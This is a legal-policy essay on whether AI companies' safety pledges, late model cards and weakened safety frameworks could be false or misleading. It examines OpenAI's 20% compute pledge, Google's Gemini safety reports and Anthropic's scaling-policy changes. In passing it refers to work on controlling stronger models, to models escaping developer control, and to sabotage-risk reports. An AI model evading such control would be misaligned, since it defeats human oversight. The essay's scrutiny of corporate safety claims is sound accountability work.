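The pledge was material to the researchers OpenAI hoped to hire, because computing power determines which experiments they can run. OpenAI ended the announcement with an invitation to apply and told machine learning experts who had never worked on alignment that "this is your time to make the switch!" Leike promoted the amount himself, posting that "20% of compute is not a small amount", as AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) reported. He told Wiblin that it was far more than a threefold increase in OpenAI's investment in alignment.

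It is harder to show that ChatGPT's customers cared about the pledge. The research concerned systems that did not exist yet, and the chatbot they were paying for would work the same whether or not OpenAI provided the promised computing power.

Investors had a reason to care about the pledge, since giving up a fifth of its computing power would leave OpenAI with less for products. But that means breaking the pledge probably saved OpenAI money, which would complicate an investor lawsuit. Investors could respond that a company willing to mislead recruits may also mislead shareholders, though this is a much vaguer reason for the pledge to matter to them.

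### What OpenAI's leaders intended

Kahn's sources disagree about when the shortages began, and a fraud case could depend on who is right. Five of them said access to computing got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman, the staff revolted, and Altman returned. Sutskever then stopped working at the company, which left the team without anyone influential enough to win arguments over its budget. If these five are right, OpenAI may have made the promise sincerely and then changed its priorities.

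Another source said the shortages began when the team was formed, which would suggest that OpenAI never reserved the computing power. The two accounts are partly compatible, since a problem that "worsened" in November may already have existed in July.

Leike seems to have believed in the pledge. He told Wiblin it showed that OpenAI was "actually really serious about this problem", and was confident that he could get even more computing power with a good plan. His sincerity is of limited help to OpenAI because he did not control the budget. A company can commit fraud through an employee who believes what he writes if the executives behind the statement know it is false.

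The records most likely to settle the question are:

- the proposal for the pledge and the executives' approval of it, with any calculation of what 20% meant and what it would cost
- the inventory of chips and purchase orders on July 5, 2023
- the quarterly computing budgets from then on, including those of other teams that worked on superintelligence alignment
- the team's flex requests and the reasons for refusing them
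- messages among Altman, Sutskever, Leike, McGrew and Murati about when the computing would arrive

A schedule from June 2023 that put most of the pledged computing power in the fourth year would badly damage a fraud claim. A message from the same month in which an executive called the 20% figure a recruiting slogan would greatly strengthen the claim. The published accounts don't describe any such schedule or message.

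### Claims under the law at the time

Promissory fraud requires a promise made with no intention of keeping it. The most plausible plaintiff is a researcher who gave up a better-paid job to join the team. Daily Journal advises lawyers to look for facts that clashed with the promise when the defendant made it, such as inconsistent conduct, a known inability to perform, or contradictory statements. Inability fits this case poorly because OpenAI pledged computing power it had already secured. Inconsistent conduct is a stronger basis for a claim, especially if the first budget after the announcement reserved nothing for the research.

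The plaintiff could also point to who refused the team's requests. In *Tenzer v. Superscope*, the case about an unpaid finder's fee, the Supreme Court of California recounted that the company's inside directors all voted against paying. They included relatives of the man who had allegedly promised the fee. If the executives who approved OpenAI's pledge also turned down the team's requests, a jury might doubt that they ever meant to honor the pledge.

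OpenAI would reply that it did much of what it announced. It assembled a team, which had about 25 people near the end, gave it some computing power, and published its research in December 2023 on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one. That looks more like underfunding a real project than inventing a fake one. Without internal documents, the fraud claim would probably fail.

California's three-year limit may also have run out for the people with the best evidence, the team members who saw the company refuse repeated requests in the autumn of 2023. Someone who first learned of the shortfall from Kahn's article would have until May 2027.

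In a fraud case, OpenAI can argue that it sincerely meant the narrow version of its pledge. But under the FTC's consumer protection test, it would also be responsible for a false meaning that reasonable readers took from the pledge, and press coverage shows that people did take it to mean 20% of all OpenAI's computing power. The announcement described a research plan and advertised jobs but did not offer anything for sale, so the FTC would need evidence that OpenAI used the pledge to win customers, for example in a presentation to a corporate buyer. California's attorney general would have a somewhat easier case under the UCL, which does not make materiality a separate element. The UCL's time limit is four years, so a claim over the original announcement would generally have to be filed by July 2027.

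An investor's claim looks weakest. OpenAI was a private company, so someone who bought its shares would have to show that they relied directly on the pledge. They would also have to show that they lost money because OpenAI spent less on long-term research than it had announced, and such a loss is hard to imagine.

### The letter to the senators

On July 22, 2024, Brian Schatz and four other senators sent OpenAI a letter (US Senate, 2024) asking whether it planned to honor its commitment to dedicate "20 percent of its computing resources to research on AI safety". If so, they asked the company to describe the steps it was taking, and if not, to give the actual percentage.

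OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied on July 31. He wrote that the company had promised "at least 20 percent" of the computing it "had secured" by July 2023 to AI safety over several years. He said the commitment was "always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company" and that OpenAI continued to uphold it. That passage contained no figure for the computing used so far. Altman restated the commitment on X the next day, in a post that NDTV reproduced.

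Kwon's answer must be tested for falsity separately from the pledge, and a plaintiff may find it easier to attack because it describes the past and present. His denial that the computing power was for a single team has good support, since OpenAI said in the announcement that it expected many teams to contribute, and Leike had said much the same in 2023. His claim that it was for safety efforts in general has much less support, because in the announcement OpenAI named superintelligence alignment and treated the safety of current products as separate work. The senators had used the broader phrase "AI safety", which may explain Kwon's wording but does not show what OpenAI had "always intended".

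The broader description could have made the pledge far easier to keep. In 2023, Leike told Filan that work on aligning OpenAI's current models had spread across many other teams and probably involved more than a hundred people. If the computing power they used counted toward the pledge, OpenAI might have reached 20% without giving the Superalignment team any more.

Kwon also confirmed a different amount from the one the senators asked about. They asked about 20% of OpenAI's current computing, which is 60 units in the hypothetical example. Kwon confirmed a share of what the company "had secured" a year earlier, which would be 20 units or perhaps only 5. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) reported that OpenAI would keep its promise to allocate 20% of "its computing resources". If a news agency missed the difference, a court could well find the answer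 misleading, even though "had secured" was accurate.

The statement that OpenAI continued to uphold the commitment is the hardest to disprove. If the company could leave nearly all the computing until 2027, it could say this truthfully after providing almost none of it. But most readers would take the statement to mean that the research was on track, so it was a half-truth if OpenAI had no plan to provide the rest. The drafts of the letter would be useful evidence, as would any total for safety computing that Kwon had at the time. A calculation from 2023 that already included product safety would support his account. If the broader description first appeared after Fortune published its story, the word "always" would look made up.

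Even a false answer would be difficult to sue over, because the senators lost no money. Knowingly lying to Congress can be a federal crime, but for congressional inquiries the law mainly covers authorized investigations and reviews, and this request came from five individual senators rather than a committee. Altman's post is a better basis for a consumer claim because he addressed the public, including ChatGPT's users, though an enforcer would still have to connect the post to sales.

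### If SB 53 had applied

SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about a developer's "management of catastrophic risk" but does not define "management", so OpenAI could argue that the term does not cover a research budget. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* lists ten topics that a safety framework must cover. They include tests, safeguards, security and internal governance, but not spending on research. Under the definition reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the risk must also come from the "development, storage, use, or deployment of a frontier model". OpenAI could point out that Leike had told Wiblin his team wanted to solve "alignment problems that we don't really have yet".

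The state would have the better argument about this budget. In the announcement, OpenAI warned that superintelligence could lead to human extinction and thought it could arrive within the decade. It also wrote that "managing these risks" would require solving the alignment problem, and that phrase is very close to the statute's. The statutory definition also includes a model that escapes its developer's control, which is what the team was trying to prevent. Senator Grassley (2024) noted in a letter that OpenAI had described the team as a way to address "catastrophic risks".

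SB 53 covers Kwon's letter less clearly, because OpenAI stretched the pledge to all safety work, including subjects such as bias that are outside the law's definition of catastrophic risk. A company can more easily argue that SB 53 does not apply when it describes its safety spending loosely.

The state's biggest advantage would be on intent. SB 53's good-faith exception protects only statements that were also reasonable, and it is hard to call a pledge reasonable if the company announced a percentage before deciding what it was a percentage of. If OpenAI had no method for calculating the 20%, the state could win without the message about a recruiting slogan. Kwon's good faith would matter, but so would whether he had checked the budgets before writing that OpenAI was upholding its commitment.

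The fine might not have applied to the original pledge, because OpenAI's 2022 revenue was far below the statute's threshold for a large developer. By the time of the letter, its revenue was probably high enough, but to qualify, the company also had to have begun training a model using more than 10^26 operations.

SB 53's separate ban on false claims about following a safety framework would not have applied, because OpenAI made the pledge in a blog post. If OpenAI had written the 20% pledge into its framework, failing to provide the computing power would have been a violation regardless of intent. This gives developers a reason to keep their research budgets out of their frameworks.

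## Safety reports that came late or not at all

Anyone can check whether a new model came with a system card, though outsiders could not check how many chips OpenAI gave its safety researchers. Between February 2025 and February 2026, OpenAI, Google and xAI each released at least one major model or product without publishing a safety report the same day. A missing report is usually not a false statement, but some of the companies' explanations for late or missing reports were specific enough that they could be false, and these may carry more legal risk than the delay.

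### Five releases and their safety reports

TIME reported most of the 2025 dates in this table, and Gallagher described the 2026 case.

| Release | Date | Safety report | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Deep Research, a tool that researches questions on the web | February 2025 | 22 days later | OpenAI had done "rigorous safety testing" |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 25, 2025 | Short card on April 16, fuller one on April 28 | The release was "experimental" |
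| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | None planned | It was "not a frontier model" |
| xAI's Grok 4 | July 2025 | Card dated August 20 | None in TIME's report |
| Google's updated Gemini 3 Deep Think | February 12, 2026 | A week later, in the card for Gemini 3.1 Pro | Tests of Gemini 3 Pro already covered it |

Google gave more than one account of the missing safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On April 2, a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before releasing it and that a report was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). The next day, Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that there was no report because the release was experimental. Google published the first safety report, a model card, when it relabeled the model a "preview". Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a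 think tank, called that card "meager" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after its release*).

Sixty UK lawmakers accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust" in an open letter that the campaign group PauseAI published on August 29, 2025. They said Google had broken its Seoul commitments by reporting late and not disclosing whether government agencies had tested the model. They asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, and to name its outside testers. Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*).

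TIME reported the same day that xAI had yet to publish a safety report for Grok 4. xAI's model card for Grok 4 is dated earlier, August 20, so either TIME missed it or xAI posted it after that date. xAI was also late with its safety framework. It published a draft in February 2025, the deadline it had accepted at Seoul, but Gallagher notes that the draft consisted largely of placeholders. xAI published a fuller version six months later.

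In February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini spends longer on hard problems. The update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When Gallagher's group asked about new risk evaluations, Google said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. It later added that further tests had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro. Mowshowitz reports in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that Deep Think had been running on that model.

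### The law on silence and half-truths

Suppose a developer's tests find that a new model gives novices real help with making a pathogen. It could announce that the tests found no such help, which would be a false statement. It could write "we tested this model extensively for biological risks" and leave out the result, which would be a half-truth. Or it could release the model and never mention the tests. The public is equally ignorant in each case, but securities law generally does not make a company liable for saying nothing.

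The US Supreme Court unanimously confirmed in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024) that breaking a disclosure rule does not by itself violate the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements. A subsidiary of Macquarie stored fuel oil, including a high-sulfur type whose use in shipping a United Nations agency had decided to restrict from 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the restriction in its reports to investors. In 2018 it announced that customers were renting less storage, and its share price fell by about 41%. Moab, an investor, argued that an SEC rule had required Macquarie to disclose the trend. The Court held that an omission violates this part of Rule 10b-5 only if it makes something the company did say misleading. It compared a pure omission to a child not telling his parents that he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child telling them that he had dessert.

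So a shareholder in Alphabet, Google's parent company, could not sue under that part of the rule merely because Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. A legal duty to publish one, such as SB 53's, would not change this. Section 11 is stricter for companies going public, because it also covers the omission of facts that a registration statement must contain. But no SEC rule specifically requires AI safety test results.

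The FTC treats omissions similarly, but it also holds that offering a product for sale implies that it is fit for its normal use. A company that sells a coding agent it knows will delete customers' files can therefore deceive those customers without saying anything about safety. But the FTC does not count every undisclosed danger as deception. In *International Harvester* (1984), it found that a manufacturer had acted unfairly, but not deceptively, by failing to warn farmers adequately that its tractors could spray hot fuel. Unfairness requires substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid, and a late system card rarely causes such injury.

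A company can also be liable under California law for what it leaves out. In *Daugherty v. American Honda* (2006), a state appeals court held under a related consumer statute that an omission is actionable only if it contradicts something the company said or concerns a fact the company had a duty to disclose. No statute required a system card in 2025, so an enforcer would have had to identify a company statement that the omission contradicted.

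### Whether a promise to publish gives silence a meaning

In *Macquarie*, the Court defined a pure omission as silence in circumstances that "do not give any particular meaning to that silence". An earlier promise might give silence a meaning. If lifeguards promise to raise a red flag whenever the water is dangerous, swimmers will take the absence of a flag to mean the water is safe. Similarly, if a developer promises to announce any model that crosses a dangerous threshold, it will mislead people by releasing such a model without an announcement.

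The White House commitment differed from the red flag because Google and OpenAI promised a report for every covered model, whether its results were good or bad. A missing report is therefore not evidence of good or bad results. A customer could still wrongly conclude, for example, that the model was too weak to need a report, but that is hard to believe of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google was promoting as better than its rivals.

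The companies' best defense is that everyone could see the report was missing. Customers who knew about the promise could see that the company had not yet kept it, and customers who had never heard of the promise expected no report, so neither group would have been deceived. Fortune also pointed out the gap within about two weeks. This defense is probably enough to defeat a claim that rests on silence alone.

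The defense fails if a company keeps advertising a practice it has dropped. On its *Frontier Safety* page, Google now invites readers to see "the full results from our evaluations" in its safety reports. If Google stopped publishing those results and left the sentence up, an enforcer could challenge it as a false claim about current practice. To use this argument against the 2025 releases, an enforcer would need to find a similar sentence that was online at the time.

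The defense is also weaker against a partial report. The April 16 card for Gemini 2.5 Pro did not mention outside testing, according to PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*. Readers may assume that a published card covers the important tests, so an omission can make the card a half-truth. Under the general law, a partial report can therefore be riskier than no report, which gives a cautious lawyer a reason to recommend publishing nothing.

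A promise could itself be fraudulent if the company never meant to keep it. But Google, OpenAI and xAI all published some of what they had promised, even if late, which suggests they had at least some intention of keeping their promises. The wording of the commitments also makes a claim against them harder. PauseAI accuses Google only of violating the "spirit" of the Seoul commitment to assess risks before deployment, because that commitment covers when a company assesses a model and sets no date for publishing the results.

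### Whether the explanations were true

Google chose the label "experimental" for its own release, so the label is hard to call false. Doshi's account of what it meant is easier to check. According to TIME, Doshi said that Google made experimental releases in a limited way, to collect feedback before the production launch. But days earlier, Google had opened the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users and posted that it wanted the model in "more people's hands asap". That isn't limited in any ordinary sense. Still, Google had announced the wider release itself, so it was hardly hiding the release. It also published a model card at the preview stage, sooner than Doshi had said it would.

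The claim that Google had already tested the model matters more. Bankston thought the thin card suggested that Google "hadn't finished its safety testing before releasing its most powerful model", but he also offered an innocent explanation, that Google had finished testing but now held back results until the full launch. Dated test logs would show which was right. If Google ran the main dangerous-capability tests after March 25, its April 2 statement was at best a half-truth. OpenAI's claim of rigorous testing for Deep Research raises the same issue, since a report published 22 days after release doesn't establish whether OpenAI had finished testing before release.

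A developer can publish a safety report for a model it releases as a preview. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 as a "research preview" together with the *GPT-4.5 System Card*, which describes safety evaluations OpenAI ran before deployment. That makes Google's reliance on the "preview" label less convincing, but a company does not make a false statement by having a less generous disclosure policy than its rival.

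OpenAI defended its statement that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" by pointing out that its reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. If "frontier" means a company's best models, the statement was a fair opinion with its basis disclosed. But OpenAI also promoted GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, which was itself newer than GPT-4, the model that the White House commitments used as an example of the frontier. OpenAI's explanation therefore does not establish that GPT-4.1 fell outside the reporting commitment. The statement would have been misleading if OpenAI had unpublished results showing that GPT-4.1 was more dangerous than GPT-4o, because readers would take "not a frontier model" as reassurance, but no such results have emerged.

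Google's statement that the updated Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro looks like the clearest falsehood of the group, because it was a specific claim about which model Google was running. Mowshowitz reports that Google later corrected it. Google could argue that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro are closely related. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes the newer model as "based on Gemini 3 Pro". But a model based on another can still behave differently, so testing only Gemini 3 Pro would not establish that Gemini 3.1 Pro is safe.

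The benchmark scores also suggest that the change of model was important. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1% on ARC-AGI-2 without Deep Think, 46 points more than Gemini 3 Pro. The updated Deep Think scored only 7.5 points more than Gemini 3.1 Pro. About 86% of the total 53.5-point gain therefore came with the new model.

Even if Deep Think had run on Gemini 3 Pro, the old evaluations would not necessarily have been enough. Google can sensibly reuse a stronger model's results for a weaker one, as Google DeepMind did in its *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*, because if the stronger model cannot help build a weapon, the weaker one probably cannot either. But a weaker model's results do not show that a stronger one is safe. Google had also given an earlier Deep Think release its own safety review because of "exceptional differences" from previous models, according to The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini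 with Deep Think and flags early warning risks*.

### Google's claim that it kept its commitments

Google's later claims that it was keeping its promises are easier to challenge than the promises themselves, as was the case with OpenAI's letter to the senators. In April 2025 Google said it was "inaccurate" to suggest that it had reneged on its commitments, and in August it told TIME that it was fulfilling them. These statements resemble Google's statement in the 2012 Safari case, in which the government said the company had falsely implied that it followed an advertising code.

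The resemblance is limited because the advertising code had a clear disclosure rule, while the Seoul text is open to interpretation on timing. By August, Google had published several reports and told TIME that its testers included the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and the companies Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. It could then reasonably say that it had explained how outsiders were involved. Its denial in April is harder to defend, since the card it had just published did not mention outside testing and the company had not answered Fortune's questions about it.

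Google's August reply contained a better candidate for a half-truth. The company wrote that its models undergo "rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI and other third-party testers" as part of development, and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". Most readers would conclude that UK AISI had checked the model before the public could use it. But Google told TIME that it had shared the model with UK AISI only after the March 25 release. Google could correctly respond that development continued until the final version came out in June, but an ordinary reader would not consider a model still in development when hundreds of millions of people can use it.

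TIME printed the date alongside the statement, so its readers were not misled. Fortune published the same statement without the date. A court that looks at the overall impression might find the statement misleading in Fortune but not in TIME, although the outcome would depend on what Google told each reporter.

### Whether anyone protected by the law was misled about something important

Consumer law is more likely to cover these explanations, because the companies were talking about products that people were using or paying for. A business choosing a model for its customer service might want to know whether anyone outside Google had tested it. But it would care much more about whether the tests took place than about whether the report arrived in March or April. A false claim that testing was completed is therefore more likely to be material than a false reason for a late report.

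Investors are unlikely to recover anything. OpenAI and xAI were private companies, and Alphabet's shareholders would have to show that a misstatement about a model card had inflated the share price. Lawmakers were the audience that cared most, but neither securities nor consumer law protects them in that role.

There is little public evidence of intent to mislead. Google's first reply about Deep Think could have come from a spokesperson who misunderstood an engineer. The correction supports that explanation, although Google made it only after critics had questioned the release. Internal messages showing that the press office knew about Gemini 3.1 Pro on February 12 would be stronger evidence of intent. The FTC would not need those messages for a consumer claim, but a fraud claim would probably fail without them.

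### The 2025 releases under SB 53

SB 53 requires a transparency report by release day, but it took effect on January 1, 2026, after four of the five releases. If the law had applied, the state would have had to prove that each model took more than 10^26 operations to train, but not that the developer had made a false statement. Google and OpenAI did not publish the number of operations used to train Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-4.1.

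Assuming Gemini 2.5 Pro exceeded the threshold, Google's best defense would have been that the release was "experimental". The law exempts releases whose "primary purpose" is development or evaluation, and Doshi said the purpose was to collect feedback and improve the model. The defense would probably have failed. Nearly every software company collects feedback, and if that were enough, a developer could avoid reporting by calling each release a trial. Google's post about getting the model to more people also suggests that the release was primarily meant to let people use it.

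Google would then have been 22 days late, and arguably 34, because the April 16 card had only a brief section on safety tests, probably too little to satisfy SB 53's requirement for summaries. The April 28 version described specific evaluations and mentioned outside testers. SB 53 would not have required Google to name the testers, only to disclose the extent of their involvement, which is less than the UK lawmakers asked for.

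Because SB 53 regulates models and Deep Research was a product, OpenAI might have owed no new report if it had built the tool on a model that was already public. But OpenAI said the tool ran on a version of o3, which it had not yet released. Giving customers an unreleased model through a product would still be deploying it, so the report would have been 22 days late if o3 was above the threshold.

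GPT-4.1 is a simpler case because OpenAI gave it a new name and sold it as a new model, so the only real issue is how much computing went into it. If that was more than 10^26 operations, OpenAI would have needed to publish a report on release day, even if o3 was better at everything; otherwise, it would not have needed to publish one. SB 53 also gives "not a frontier model" a definite meaning, so the claim can be false. A developer that says this in California about a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations can no longer defend it as a loose comparison with its other products.

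A Grok 4 model card published on August 20 would have been about six weeks late. xAI would probably have counted as a large developer, because SB 53 includes affiliates' revenue and xAI had merged with the social network X in March 2025. If so, it would also have needed a published framework covering all ten required topics. A draft full of placeholders would not have met that requirement, even though xAI intended to finish it later.

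### Gemini 3 Deep Think after SB 53 took effect

The Deep Think update is the only one of the five releases made while SB 53 was in effect. Google made it available to paying subscribers on February 12, 2026, so it could not easily claim that the release was mainly for evaluation. If the underlying model was Gemini 3.1 Pro, customers had access to it for seven days before Google published a card. Whether this was a violation depends on whether the model exceeded the computing threshold and on the meaning of "new" and "substantially modified", the undefined terms that determine when SB 53 requires a report.

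"New" could mean that outsiders had never had access to the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro would then have been new on February 12, even though Google had not yet announced its name. If "new" instead means trained from scratch, Google could argue that Gemini 3.1 Pro was only a modified version of Gemini 3 Pro, and the state would have to show that the modification was substantial.

A court could measure a modification by how much the developer changed the model or by how much the model's abilities changed. The second measure makes more sense for a law about catastrophic risk, because a little extra training that teaches a model to design pathogens matters more than a lot that improves its French. The state would have a strong case under that measure. Google called the update "a major upgrade" in its announcement, *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, and wrote in the card that Gemini 3.1 Pro "significantly outperforms"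 its predecessor. It also reported stronger cyber capabilities. On a test of AI research tasks, the average score rose from 1.04 to 1.27 times the human baseline.

The model did not reach any of the critical capability levels in Google's framework, so Google could reasonably argue that the danger had not changed enough to matter. But that is a poor reason to withhold the report, which exists partly so that others can see the results behind such a conclusion. If developers had to publish only when their tests found serious danger, the public would never see results that fell just short of it.

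Google's own framework might help a court decide what counts as a substantial change. The version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) then in force called for a further risk assessment when a later version of a model had "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". This provision covers testing rather than publication, but it suggests what Google itself considered substantial. According to Mowshowitz, Google maintained that the improvement did not technically trigger the framework's requirements. That is difficult to reconcile with the benchmark scores, although the framework also allowed Google to rely on an earlier assessment that was "still appropriate".

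A company might be able to release a much more capable service without owing a new report under SB 53, as long as the update only lets the same model use more computing power to answer questions. The law counts the computing used for training, not for answering questions. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes Deep Think as an optional setting, and changing a setting arguably does not modify the model. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, argued that people could already get abilities well beyond Deep Think's by using more computing power on existing models, and that companies should account for this when they first test a model.

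Google's first explanation could be a separate violation. Google told a watchdog that an evaluation of one model covered a product that ran on another, which is plausibly a false statement about how it managed catastrophic risk. Google would argue that the mistake was immaterial because its later tests found no critical danger. But when Google gave the explanation, the public had no results for the model the product ran on, and an official deciding whether to request them would have wanted to know that.

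The good-faith exception would then depend on what the spokesperson did before answering. An honest mistake would qualify only if it was also reasonable, and Google knew better than anyone which model it was running. Google has a decent defense if the press office asked the Deep Think team and got a wrong answer, but a much weaker one if nobody asked.

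## Safety frameworks that were weakened or replaced

Google defended its February 2026 release of Deep Think by arguing that its framework did not require new tests. A developer can also avoid a requirement by rewriting its framework. In its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger thresholds.

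Changing a safety policy does not make the old version false, but the old version may have been misleading if the company already knew it would not follow it. The company can also mislead people about the change itself.

### Four changes and how the public learned of them

| Change | Old rule | New rule | How the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2025 | Define the next safety level before reaching the current one | Reconsider all thresholds whenever safeguards go up a level | Changelog gave a reason, but the website summary left it out |
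| OpenAI, April 2025 | Track persuasion as a danger; stop developing models that remain Critical after safeguards | Handle persuasion elsewhere; development may continue with sufficient safeguards | OpenAI announced it, but an outsider found a change missing from its list |
| Anthropic, May 14, 2025 | Security standard covers most insiders | Security standard excludes insiders with access to key systems | Anthropic announced and explained it as a "minor revision" |
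| Anthropic, February 24, 2026 | Pause if safeguards are not ready | Delay only in certain competitive situations | Anthropic announced it and explained it at length |

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with higher numbers for stricter protection. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, the company promised in 2023 not to release an ASL-3 model until it had defined ASL-4. In May 2025 it launched Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 without having publicly defined ASL-4. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to a revision from October 2024. But the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) records under March 2025 that the company had decided not to keep a commitment to define the next level's tests in advance, because this would add "unnecessary complexity". Anthropic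 had therefore disclosed the change, but only at the end of the policy document.

In the blog post announcing its April 2025 revision, OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through other rules, such as its ban on using its tools for political campaigning. It also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI publicly acknowledged doing so. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, then pointed out that the company had also dropped its promise to test fine-tuned versions of most models and had left this off its list of changes. Such tests can reveal what a model could do for someone who trained it further for a dangerous task.

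On May 14, 2025, Anthropic added a footnote that narrowed its ASL-3 Security Standard, which is meant to prevent the theft of model weights. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but the footnote excluded anyone who has, or can request, access to "systems that process model weights". The policy does not specify how many employees that covers. If it covers most of the technical staff, the exclusion is large, and it could also matter for outside attackers, because a criminal gang that takes over such an employee's account gets the same access. Eight days later, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 under the revised standard.

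The biggest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic replaced its safety policy with version 3.0. Anthropic had described the old policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic ..." without adequate safeguards. It had also promised that "we will pause training" if a model in training became as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security and that security was not ready. *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, instead lists safeguards that the whole industry should adopt and states that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

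Anthropic still promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections. It also promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, or if every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards and Anthropic has yet to match them. Williams and Freund point out that the company did not lower any safeguard already in place. They explain that Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards that it could relax if rivals lagged behind, and now starts from weaker ones that it will strengthen if rivals strengthen theirs or if it is well ahead.

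### Why Anthropic dropped the pledge

Jared Kaplan told TIME that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic makes the same argument in more detail in its new policy, saying that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

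Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave a different emphasis in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), writing that the revision was mainly about fixing design flaws and that the poor prospects for regulation were already known. One flaw was that the next level of safeguards was out of reach. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to protect the model weights from state-backed theft by then without something close to a pause, possibly for years.

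Karnofsky called the other flaw the "grey zone". Anthropic had activated ASL-3 protections because it could no longer show that the risk from its models was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expected that a company that paused in that position would seem to be crying wolf, because it could not demonstrate the danger. He also thought the threat of a forced pause put pressure on the company's risk assessments.

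These are serious reasons for changing the policy, but they do less to defend the old wording, because most of these problems existed while Anthropic was still publishing it.

### Whether the old statements were false

Most frameworks let the developer change them. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, the board could approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. A footnote to that provision allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund note that the 2023 version had a much narrower exception, for an "extreme emergency". Anyone who read the 2025 provision would have known that the pledge was not permanent.

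But the executive summary called the policy a commitment and mentioned neither the footnote nor the power to amend, which counts against Anthropic under the FTC's overall-impression test. Karnofsky conceded that it had been "easy to get the impression" that Anthropic was committed to pausing unilaterally, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that". A commenter on the LessWrong copy of his post wrote that employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. So there is a fair case that the pledge misled people about how firm it was, even though the full text was accurate.

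A developer that promises never to weaken its safeguards and later weakens them has broken its promise, but that alone is not promissory fraud. Anthropic's policy contained no such promise. Anthropic did promise to publish each new version "before any changes take effect", and it announced version 3.0 on the day that version took effect. Whether it kept this promise may depend on whether it published the new version before the changes took effect that day. The new policy requires only publication "prior to or on" the effective date.

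The timing of a rule change matters more when the developer makes it after an event that should have triggered the old rule. Suppose a framework requires an outside audit of any model that can help build a pathogen. In March, tests show that a new model can do this. In April the developer deletes the audit requirement, and in May it releases the model and announces that it "met every requirement of our framework". The framework was not false when the developer published it, but the May announcement is misleading because it omits that the developer already had a duty to get an audit in March, before it deleted the requirement.

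Which security standard applied to Claude Opus 4 depends on when Anthropic concluded that the model might need ASL-3. If that was before May 14, the stricter standard applied, and Anthropic had to meet it or use temporary measures that gave the same assurance. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* states that the company "proactively decided" on ASL-3 in the lead-up to the release, without being sure that the model needed it. One possible explanation for the late change to the standard is that Anthropic's security met the new version but not the old one.

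Anthropic may have made the change innocently, thinking it was settling a confusion. Karnofsky recalled that people disagreed about whether ASL-3 security had to stop sophisticated employees with authorized access to the weights. The old text, however, favored the stricter reading, since it excluded only a small class of insiders. Dated records of the decision and of the security then in place would show whether Anthropic was ever out of compliance.

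The February 2026 rewrite raises a similar problem. On February 10, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, but that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule this out with confidence. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to explain how it had brought the risk from models pursuing their own goals down to acceptable levels. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed both the threshold and the requirement.

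The old policy required Anthropic to treat a model as over a threshold if it could not show otherwise, so a critic could argue that the duty had already arisen. Anthropic would have a fairly strong reply, because it had made a determination and published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway.

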